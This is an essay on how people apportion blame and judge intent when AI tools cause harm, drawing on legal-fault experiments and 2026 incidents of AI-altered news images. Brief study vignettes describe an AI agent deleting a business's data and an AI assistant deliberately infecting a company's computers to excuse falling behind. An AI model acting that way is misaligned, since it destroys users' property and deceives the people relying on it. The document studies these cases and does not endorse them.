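Researchers recruited 199 Americans online and trained them in a simplified legal test of fault. A person was at fault if he had not taken reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four cases. In one, fraudsters used a woman's TikTok videos to clone a voice and fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with a history of kidney trouble followed a diet plan that a friend had made with AI. In the third, an editor put an author's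 unpublished manuscript into an AI system, which leaked it. In the fourth, an AI agent deleted a business's data.

Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then learned that the AI could not bear legal fault, and divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules American courts use to convert percentages of fault into damages, and gave their verdicts again.

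At the outset, 69 (36 per cent) of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both cases put some fault on the AI. Participants were far more likely to do so in the manuscript and data cases, which the researchers designed so that the deployer helped cause the harm, than in the kidnapping and diet cases. People who attributed more thought or feeling to everyday AI systems were hardly more inclined to blame the AI.

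The researchers call it blame leakage when the AI's share of the blame goes to somebody other than the deployer. Three participants in the manuscript case started with the same verdict: 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the editor who had used the system, and 15 to the AI. When they had to leave the AI out, their answers differed. One gave all 15 points to the deployer. Another ended at 12 for the author, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the editor, which matches a proportional increase in every remaining share. The third ended at 25, 30 and 45, giving the deployer less blame than before and the author two and a half times as much.

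Nguyen and colleagues measured leakage in two ways. The first assumes that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share of the blame, as a company would answer for an employee. By this measure, 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI leaked, or 73 per cent. The user's share grew in 48 of them and the victim's in 40, with some overlap. The second measure allows everyone's share to grow in proportion, and by that standard 26 of 95 verdicts leaked, or 27 per cent. The first assumption is harder to defend in the kidnapping and diet cases, which supplied about a quarter of the 97 verdicts, because the researchers wrote them so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm.

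Leakage costs victims money. If the author lost $100,000 and the court deducts his share of the fault, he gets $90,000 if he was 10 per cent at fault and $75,000 if he was 25 per cent at fault. A few American states still refuse compensation to a victim who was at all at fault, so even a 1 per cent share would leave him with nothing there. The researchers propose letting victims collect everything they are owed from any negligent deployer or user. As the researchers acknowledge, this would help when blame leaks to a user who cannot pay, but not when it leaks to the victim.

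Their data also test the Path Model, because participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, duty to prevent the harm and capacity to prevent it. The model predicted well which party would get more blame. When the answers counted more heavily against one party than another, participants gave the first party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. But the model predicted the size of the shares poorly. When two parties had identical answers, their shares came within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time.

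Learning the compensation rules seldom changed participants' verdicts enough to affect who would pay. It did so in 10 of 258 verdicts under rules with a sharp threshold, and in 3 of 131 under rules without one. The exceptions seem to fit Alicke's theory. One participant cut the author's fault from 20 per cent to zero after learning that any fault would bar compensation, and explained that the author could not have foreseen what the editor did. Another lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50 per cent to 49, just below a cut-off, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

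The verdicts were hypothetical. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey, which had demanding entry questions, gave up before finishing. Nobody deliberated with other jurors or heard a lawyer argue that the company had been careless, and nobody lost money. The AI would not appear on the form in a real trial, and listing it in the experiment may have prompted some people to blame it.

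### The nearest human

Experiments on automated cars seem to conflict on whether people blame a machine less than a human. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. But in *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same mistake, however difficult the situation was.

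The studies' designs largely explain the difference. In Awad's study, the human and the machine shared a car, so participants who were reluctant to blame the machine could blame the human instead. In Franklin's, participants compared an automated car driving alone with a human driving a separate car. People may also expect more of a machine that drives by itself than of one that a human is supposed to supervise. Content made with AI tools usually resembles the shared car, because a person who is easy to identify has generated or posted it.

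Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", argued in 2019 that people are blamed for the failures of automated systems even when they had little control. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, she wrote, the human operator of a highly automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid much less attention to the plane's design, which had left them with little practice but required them to take over in an emergency.

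MIT Technology Review applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Headlines first focused on Uber's fault, but within days they focused on the safety driver's distraction. The shift was partly justified, because police had released video of her looking down just before the crash. But she could have been both distracted and a convenient person to blame.

The experimental support for Elish's idea is mixed. Awad's participants blamed the machine less than the human when both had erred, and Nguyen's often shifted the AI's share of the blame to the user. Carro and Lagnado's participants, by contrast, blamed the AI more than a user whose request was harmless. None of these studies measured whether the blame exceeded the person's actual control, which is Elish's main concern. An editor who must check fifty machine-written stories a day has less control than one who checks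 five, but vignettes seldom include the workload.

### Who should answer for AI errors

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans about more ordinary mistakes. Participants read short cases, such as one about a man who posts false news that an AI tool gave him and one about a restaurant whose chatbot gets an allergy question wrong. They then ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least (3). The average rank was about 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer or deployer and 2.2 for the AI.

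That is a narrow spread, and the average covers quite different cases. In one, a man deliberately runs a disinformation campaign, which must have moved the user closer to first place. In the restaurant case, the user could be either the owner or the customer. Half of the main sample read articles that described AI in human terms, with models that "think" and "decide", and the rest read plainer versions. The wording made no detectable difference to whom they held responsible. A single reading session may be too little exposure to have an effect, but the result does not support the fear that a publisher can shift blame simply by writing that "the AI decided" something.

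*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite order from a survey of 960 Americans in August 2025. When asked to say in their own words who should address the harms of generative AI, 48.9 per cent named the government, 46.7 per cent AI companies and only 11.6 per cent the people who use the tools. But the two surveys covered different questions. Someone can think a careless user is mainly to blame in a particular case and still want the government and the companies to prevent the next one.

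Online volunteers also know these tools unusually well. In Li's sample, 93 per cent had used generative AI and 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew survey. People who have often caught a chatbot inventing things may expect others to check its answers, and so may judge a user more harshly than a typical newspaper reader would.

Blame also falls on people who never chose the words. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who use role-play chatbots, reports that some held the platform responsible for unwelcome conversations, while others blamed the character's designer or themselves. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 684 people read about a human or AI assistant that, in some versions, deliberately infected a company's computers to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants thought worse of AI systems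 in general when the assistant was an AI, but did not think worse of humans in general when it was a human. A developer may therefore lose some public trust because of a rival's mistake.

News organisations have a similar problem with AI assistants that summarise their stories. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports BBC research in which people of all ages held the source named in a summary at least partly responsible for errors in it. Many also expected publishers and regulators to step in. By the logic of the Path Model, an outlet whose article was accurate should get no blame, because it did not cause the error and could not have prevented it. But a reader who sees only the summary, with the outlet's name next to the error, cannot tell whether the assistant or the article got it wrong, and few readers will open the link to check.

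## Whether the publisher's identity turns an accident into a message

A reader who sees a broadcaster's name next to an AI assistant's mistake may blame the broadcaster. Many people think a publisher's name has a much stronger effect, and that the public forgives a blunder by one publisher but treats the same blunder by another as a provocation. The smeared T-shirt in the Polish photograph seems to support this view, because a nationalist newspaper could have posted the same picture without anyone suspecting the paper of hiding nationalists.

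The claim is that changing only the publisher's name, and not the content, will change whether some people see a mistake, a joke or an attack. The name can affect whether people think anybody meant the harmful element, and what they think that person meant by it. It might also make people believe the content less or disapprove of it more, but those are separate effects, and most of the relevant research has measured them instead of perceived intent.

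Researchers could easily test whether the publisher's identity affects judgments of intent. They could show different groups the same picture, altered unasked by an AI tool, and attribute it to a left-wing ministry, a right-wing newspaper, a satirical site or nobody in particular. They could then ask each group whether somebody had made the change on purpose. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Real incidents are a poor substitute because the pictures differ as well as the publishers.

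### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

The closest experiment on perceived intent compares a human author with an AI. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025), 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In half of the relevant exchanges, the reply did not fit. For instance, one person says she ate fried chicken all day, and the other answers that she eats so healthily. The researchers had written every reply, but they told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and 29 that they came from an AI companion. Afterwards, participants explained the replies that did not fit.

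Participants who thought a person was replying attributed 842 of the odd replies to irony and 177 to a misunderstanding. Those who thought it was an AI chose irony 634 times and misunderstanding 455 times. Each group saw about 1,200 of these replies, so the share attributed to misunderstanding rose from roughly 15 per cent to 39. Electrode recordings also differed. About half a second after the key word, ironic replies usually produce a signal that researchers associate with working out a non-literal meaning. That signal was a little over half as large when participants believed an AI had written the reply as when they believed a person had.

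Irony was still the most common explanation for the AI's odd replies. In this study, the supposed author affected whether people saw a mistake, but made little difference to whether those who saw irony called it sarcastic or humorous. The sample was small and young, and Rao and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

The result helps explain why "the AI did it" can sound plausible, but it cannot show how people judge a publisher, because the AI companion replied by itself, while a press officer who posts an altered picture could have asked for the change or noticed it. A critic can accept that AI tools make mistakes and still suspect the press officer.

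### Outlets' names and their presumed motives

People who believe that a source wants to mislead them also judge its statements more strictly. In *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true*, Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023) gave 672 American Republicans and Democrats six real scientific findings, each with an invented news report that slanted it towards one party's politics without saying anything strictly false. One finding was that unsafe abortions account for between 4.7 and 13.2 per cent of maternal deaths worldwide. The report on it said that abortion was killing mothers and accounted for up to 13.2 per cent of those deaths.

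Participants rated how much the outlet was trying to mislead its audience, and then said whether the report was true or false. The more they suspected the outlet, the more often they answered "false", with a correlation of −0.56. We can't tell from this correlation alone which judgement came first, because people who find a report misleading may infer a bad motive from it.

A second experiment, with 509 people and 24 short stories, established the direction of the effect by stating the source's motive. In one story, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally and reports 500. Some participants read that he was trying to inform the public accurately, and others that he was trying to make the politician look popular. Although all participants knew the facts, the odds that they called a report true were about 13 times higher when the source meant to inform. Handley-Miner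 and colleagues expect this effect only for somewhat inaccurate claims, not wildly wrong ones. A portrait with a slightly slimmer nose might count as somewhat inaccurate, but an image in which a phone has become a gun would not.

The first experiment also varied the outlet's name. Some participants read that the report came from "a news outlet", and others from one of eight real ones, such as CNN, the *New York Times*, Fox News or Breitbart. The researchers predicted that people would suspect an outlet more when the slant suited its politics, so the slant in the abortion report would look more deliberate from Fox News than from CNN.

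The publishers' names made little difference to perceived intent. In their supplementary information, Handley-Miner and colleagues report a difference of about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance. They had also wrongly classed the *Wall Street Journal* as a Republican-leaning outlet, although participants rated it as moderate. When they left it out, the difference grew to 0.21 of a point among Republicans and became statistically significant, but among Democrats it was almost nil. In another analysis they found a difference of more than a full point, but they included only the 292 participants whose answers already pointed in the predicted direction, which almost guaranteed that result.

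Stating a motive explicitly therefore had a large effect, while giving a name from which people could guess a motive had a small one. Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, found something similar for belief. In July 2017 they showed 3,932 Americans a news excerpt about health-care reform under a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. Some versions ended with the correct statement that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until 26, and others with the false statement that they would lose it at 18.

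People who read the false version rated the false claim as more accurate, whichever header they saw. The only clear exception was that Democrats believed it less under the Fox header, by 0.2 on a four-point scale, and even then their response did not differ significantly from that of Republicans. The participants did not know that the sentence was false, so they had no reason to wonder whether CNN or Fox had got it wrong on purpose. The study therefore measures how people react before an error is exposed, and suspicion of an ulterior motive usually comes afterwards.

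### Excuses for one's own side

Galak and Critcher (2022), in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, studied that later stage. In four experiments with 1,839 Americans, participants read a newspaper article about Steve Wooley, an invented New Mexico politician described as either a Democrat or a Republican. The article reported that he had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers, and it cited evidence against the claim. Participants then rated how likely the claim was to be true, how likely Wooley was to believe it, and whether he was justified in making it.

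People on both sides judged their own politician's claim more favourably on all three questions. On a seven-point scale, people a typical distance from the political centre rated their own side's claim about 1.2 points more likely to be true than the other side's, 0.3 points more likely to be an honest belief, and 0.7 points more justifiable. The published coefficients of 0.59, 0.14 and 0.34 are half of each gap. Galak and Critcher adjusted the last two figures for participants' earlier answers, so the honesty gap, for example, excludes differences explained by whether people thought the claim was true.

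The gap on honest belief, the one relevant to accidents, is the smallest of the three. On average, participants accepted that Wooley had said something false but leaned towards thinking he believed it. Later experiments in the series found that people were much more lenient about their own side's falsehoods when these advanced the party's policies than when a politician made things up about his own past.

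In *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann found that party affiliation had a weak effect on whether people judged a politician to have lied. In two experiments, 1,040 Democrats and Republicans read about an invented politician who deceived an interviewer about a neutral subject such as unemployment or taxes, either by saying something false or by saying something true that implied a falsehood. They rated whether the politician had lied. Both sides were slightly harsher on the other party's politicians, but most people still agreed that a politician from their own party had lied.

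Participants greatly overestimated how biased other people would be. Democrats predicted that Republicans' verdicts on misleading but true statements would differ by 2.4 standard deviations between the two parties, but the real gap was small. Republicans made the same kind of error about Democrats, and both groups made a milder version of it about their own party. This mistake may partly explain the popular idea that everyone judges an accident by who published it. People who see a few furious comments from the other side may assume they are typical.

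### What could reconcile the studies

Galak and Critcher's results seem to disagree with those of Reins and Wiegmann, partly because the studies measured different things. The large partisan gaps in the Wooley experiments concern whether the claim was true and whether making it was acceptable. The gap on what Wooley believed was weak, at 0.3 points out of a possible six. That gap may understate the full effect, because people who already think a claim is true have no need to excuse it as an honest error.

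The studies also differ in whether they held the content fixed. Wooley's false claim about the minimum wage always supported his party's position, so the claim changed with his party. Conservative participants may have been defending his argument as much as him. Reins and Wiegmann had politicians of both parties make the same claims on neutral subjects, and Clayton and colleagues used a provision that both parties liked. In these studies, identity alone had little effect.

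Research on belief supports this explanation. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports that people were much more likely to call a politician's statement true when it matched their own views, with an effect size of about 0.66. Their ability to tell true statements from false ones improved much less, by about 0.08. According to PsyPost, surveys by Oliver Hahl and colleagues found that voters also applied different standards, holding politicians they disliked to the strict facts but caring more about "moral truth" when they judged a politician they liked.

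How much room a story leaves for interpretation also matters. Reins and Wiegmann presented the politicians as deliberately deceiving people, whereas Galak and Critcher left open whether Wooley believed his own claim. After an AI accident, the public often knows almost nothing about what the person who posted the picture was thinking, so that person's name might matter more than in any of these experiments. Reins and Wiegmann's results give some reason for doubt. They expected more bias in the ambiguous cases, where a politician had only implied a falsehood, but found no significant difference.

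On this evidence, a publisher's name probably shifts the average person's judgement of intent only a little. The effect could plausibly be larger when the error serves something the publisher is known to want, for example if a government's tool removed its opponents' slogan.

### Two altered pictures of Alex Pretti

Two enhanced pictures spread after immigration agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, and they raised very different suspicions. One was made from his Department of Veterans Affairs staff portrait, which showed him in his nurse's scrubs. MS NOW, the American cable channel formerly called MSNBC, used an altered version on air, on its website and on YouTube. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) lists broader shoulders, a deeper tan and a less prominent nose among the changes. The channel said it had taken the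 picture from the internet without realising it had been edited, and it later replaced the picture on YouTube with an explanatory note.

The podcaster Joe Rogan thought the motive was obvious. Referring to the shooting, he said, "They made him handsome, so people would be more sympathetic to him," according to Fox News. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW* notes that he wrongly assumed the channel had altered the image itself. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly suggests in *MS NOW Forced to Take Down ‘AI-Enhanced’ Image of Alex Pretti* (2026), published on her website, that the channel "or someone from whom they got the picture" wanted its hero to look better, but she adds that she doesn't know who did it.

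The edit suited the channel's sympathies, as Rogan and Kelly saw them. But a request to sharpen the portrait could have produced it, because image tools can beautify faces unasked, as an editing model did in tests by He and colleagues. It is also unclear who made the edit, so we don't know what that person typed. MS NOW's own part looks like carelessness. Kelly fairly applied the editor's responsibility when she said that the channel used the picture, whoever had made it, but her theory about its motive needed more evidence than she gave.

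The portrait comes closest to a natural experiment among these cases, because PetaPixel's headline indicates that several major outlets aired it. If the public had forgiven one channel and condemned another for the same file, that would support the claim about publishers' names. Rogan and Kelly criticized MS NOW, but perhaps only because they saw its version, and nobody has measured how viewers of the other outlets reacted.

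The second picture was the enhanced video frame in which some viewers took Pretti's phone for a weapon. PolitiFact (2026) examined a version that shows something like a handgun in Pretti's right hand. Raymond Thomas, a retired American general, had posted it on X without a caption, in reply to statements about the shooting by Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, and the attorney general, Pam Bondi. Videos show Pretti holding a phone. His gun was in a holster on his belt until an agent removed it. PolitiFact thought someone might have made the picture by asking an AI tool to enhance a screenshot.

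Without a caption, viewers had to work out what Thomas meant. Those who believed that Pretti had threatened the agents could take the post as proof, and those who distrusted the government could take it as a smear. Thomas may have believed the picture was real and had no message in mind beyond showing it. The harm was the same in each case, because the picture showed Pretti holding a gun when he was holding a phone.

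The other side made a similar mistake. On 30 January Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, displayed an AI-enhanced picture of the scene in a Senate speech. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, his office expressed regret and said staff had not realised the picture had been edited. Particle News also reports that Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at Berkeley, had pointed out a headless agent, missing hands, and a leg that merged with a gun.

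The headless agent, like the altered faces in the Polish photograph, suggests that nobody planned the errors. But someone who knew that the "gun" was a phone could still have posted the picture to mislead people, so Durbin's office and Thomas each have to answer for what they knew when they showed it.

### When the publisher says it is a joke

In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of a woman whom federal agents had arrested after a protest, altered so that she appeared to be crying. The White House didn't claim to have made a mistake, and an official answered critics by promising that the memes would continue. Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, quotes David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies misinformation, as saying that calling the picture a meme seemed like an attempt "to cast it as a joke or humorous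 post".

A month later the White House shared a video that somebody had altered with AI to make Brady Tkachuk appear to insult Canadians. Tkachuk plays for a Canadian club, Ottawa, but was on the American ice-hockey team that had just beaten Canada for Olympic gold. He said the words were not his. The alteration was plainly deliberate, so the only dispute was over what it meant. An American fan could take it as teasing between rivals, while a Canadian could take it as an insult from a government that had spent a year threatening Canada with tariffs and annexation. Tkachuk had his own complaint, because the video used his face to mock his club's supporters.

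The publisher's identity was much of the reason people took the clip as a message. If an anonymous fan account had posted it, it would probably have passed as a crude joke, because a fan doesn't speak for a government. People have good reason to read some official meaning into a government's statements about another country. The publisher's identity changed the act itself, not just how the audience saw it, since an insult from a head of state's office can affect trade talks in a way that a teenager's can't.

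Calling the clip a joke doesn't answer Tkachuk's complaint either. In criminal law terms, the White House intended to publish the false words, whether or not it meant anyone to believe them, and doing so for amusement is a motive that doesn't negate that intent.

*The Onion* is at the other extreme, because its readers expect it to invent everything. The satirical newspaper published AI-made images without noticing. An ordinary newspaper that did the same would have had to retract them as false, but a satirical story doesn't claim to show a real event, so an artificial face in it misleads nobody about the news. Readers may still object that a publication they value for human wit, or its freelance illustrators and photographers, has lost something to a machine. The oversight is therefore a matter of craft and honesty about labour, whereas at a news agency it would be a factual error. Nobody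 has measured how *The Onion*'s readers reacted, so this is an argument about what they could reasonably object to.

Experiments on satire suggest that a humorous source sometimes makes people more critical. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* found that people rejected false claims that favoured their own side more often when the claims came from satire than when they came from elsewhere. For claims that hurt their own side, the source made no detectable difference. A satirical site's reputation therefore protects readers best against stories they would like to be true. It protects them less well when a screenshot circulates without the site's name, because they can't use the source to recognise the joke.

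### The sharpened handbag

On election night in November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a reporter at the *Free Press*, attended a party for Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan. She posted a photograph of a woman's shoes and handbag on X, along with a list of the designer goods she had seen there. The post clearly implied that El-Sayed's supporters were rich. *Vanity Fair* then pointed out that the shoes and bag had details that the real designs lack.

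Reingold admitted using ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the picture, but argued that it still showed a real woman wearing Valentino shoes and carrying a Chanel bag, and that "the observation holds". The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* replied that details a tool invents are lies almost by default. The left-leaning site Raw Story used the word "smear" in its headline, *'Most loyal' Bari Weiss soldier humiliated as AI-altered El-Sayed smear goes viral* (2026). Bari Weiss founded the *Free Press* and now runs CBS News.

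Reingold's explanation is close to the one the Polish ministry gave, but her case differs because her political message was intentional, and she never denied it. The invented details probably weren't intentional, because a fake-looking buckle did nothing for her argument and gave her critics something to attack. Calling the post a smear treats the message and the invented details as one act. If she photographed a real woman with those accessories, the accusation of wealth was hers to defend or withdraw, but ChatGPT added the false buckle, and her failure was to post the image without checking or labelling it. She could settle most of the dispute by publishing the original photograph.

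Her defence also has a weak point, because readers have to take her word for the observation. A journalist who adds a picture to a claim is offering evidence, and an enhancement that changes the goods in the picture spoils that evidence even if the claim is true.

### What the reactions are evidence of

The hostile readings follow political lines. Conservative commentators thought MS NOW's portrait was deliberate, and a left-leaning site thought the same of Reingold's handbag. These reactions are weak evidence that people judge intent by who published the image.

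The reports quote Rogan, Kelly and the two websites accurately, but the quotations don't show how many others agreed. Commentators earn their living by having strong opinions, and journalists pick out the sharpest ones. Viewers who shrugged at the portrait did not post about it, so even a count of hostile posts would reflect only people who felt like posting. The publishers also made different errors in different circumstances, so the incidents cannot separate the effect of the publisher's name from the effect of the picture.

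Some reactions also go against the pattern. In the Polish case, wPolityce.pl mocked the ministry but thought its explanation was probably true, and Kelly admitted that she did not know who had altered the portrait. These reactions suggest that evidence about how a picture was made can persuade even people who dislike the publisher, if they look at it.

Whether people call an error a lie affects more than the publisher's reputation. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reviews earlier research suggesting that people discount information more readily when its source deceived them than when the source made an honest mistake. A critic who proves that a picture is a deliberate fake may therefore reduce its influence more than a publisher who apologises for an accident, so both sides have a reason to argue about intent even after everybody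 agrees that the picture is wrong.

### When a record is fair evidence

A publisher's past conduct is a sensible basis for the starting odds in Bayes' rule, so using it is not in itself prejudice. The difficulty is deciding which past conduct is relevant.

Criminal courts have long faced this question. At the "brides in the bath" trial in England in 1915, prosecutors had to prove that George Joseph Smith had murdered a wife who drowned in her bath. The judge let them show that two more of his wives had drowned the same way. One such death could be an accident, but it was very unlikely that all three were. In American federal courts, prosecutors may not use a defendant's earlier acts to argue that he is a bad man who probably did it again, but they may use them to prove intent or the absence of an accident.

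A publisher's earlier acts help show intent because they resemble the act in question. The White House has openly posted altered images and promised more, so it is fair to assume that the next mocking picture on its account is deliberate. That record is much weaker evidence that a smeared banner in an ordinary White House photograph is deliberate, because mocking someone publicly is different from secretly removing something from a picture. A record of quietly cropping out protesters would be far more relevant.

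The record must also be the publisher's own. TheWrap reports that Rogan called the portrait the opposite of what CNN did to him during the pandemic, when he accused it of making him look ill. Even if he was right about CNN, MS NOW is a different channel whose staff had nothing to do with his grievance. Judging one by the other treats the "liberal media" as one person with one motive. Companies and parties do have records, but those records become weaker evidence as the people and rules change.

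Even when an outlet's past record is relevant, people who sincerely judge by it can go wrong because they remember it selectively. Suppose an outlet has published 100 altered pictures over ten years, five of them altered on purpose. The fair starting estimate that the next one is deliberate is 5 per cent. A hostile reader who remembers all five scandals but only five of the 95 innocent mistakes will start at 50 per cent. A loyal reader who remembers all the innocent mistakes but only one of the scandals will start at about 1 per cent.

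Real Democrats and Republicans know different things about politicians, so a difference in their judgements might reflect knowledge of the politicians' records rather than simple loyalty. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* tried to rule out that explanation by assigning people to groups. According to a summary by ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian campaign against misinformation, the 1,400 American participants accepted information that suited their assigned group more readily than information that didn't. They had no history with the group, so some of the bias must come from belonging to a side. The finding concerns what people believe, not whether they think an error was deliberate, but it makes it hard to trust one's own sense of judging only by the record.

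Critics can test their judgment by imagining that a publisher they like had released the same picture, and asking what evidence they would need to call it deliberate. If their standard changes, they should be able to point to similar past conduct that explains the difference. That would have been difficult in Poznań, where Sobkowiak-Czarnecka was too new to her post to have much of a record in it, so critics who were certain of her motive were relying on their opinion of the government she had joined.
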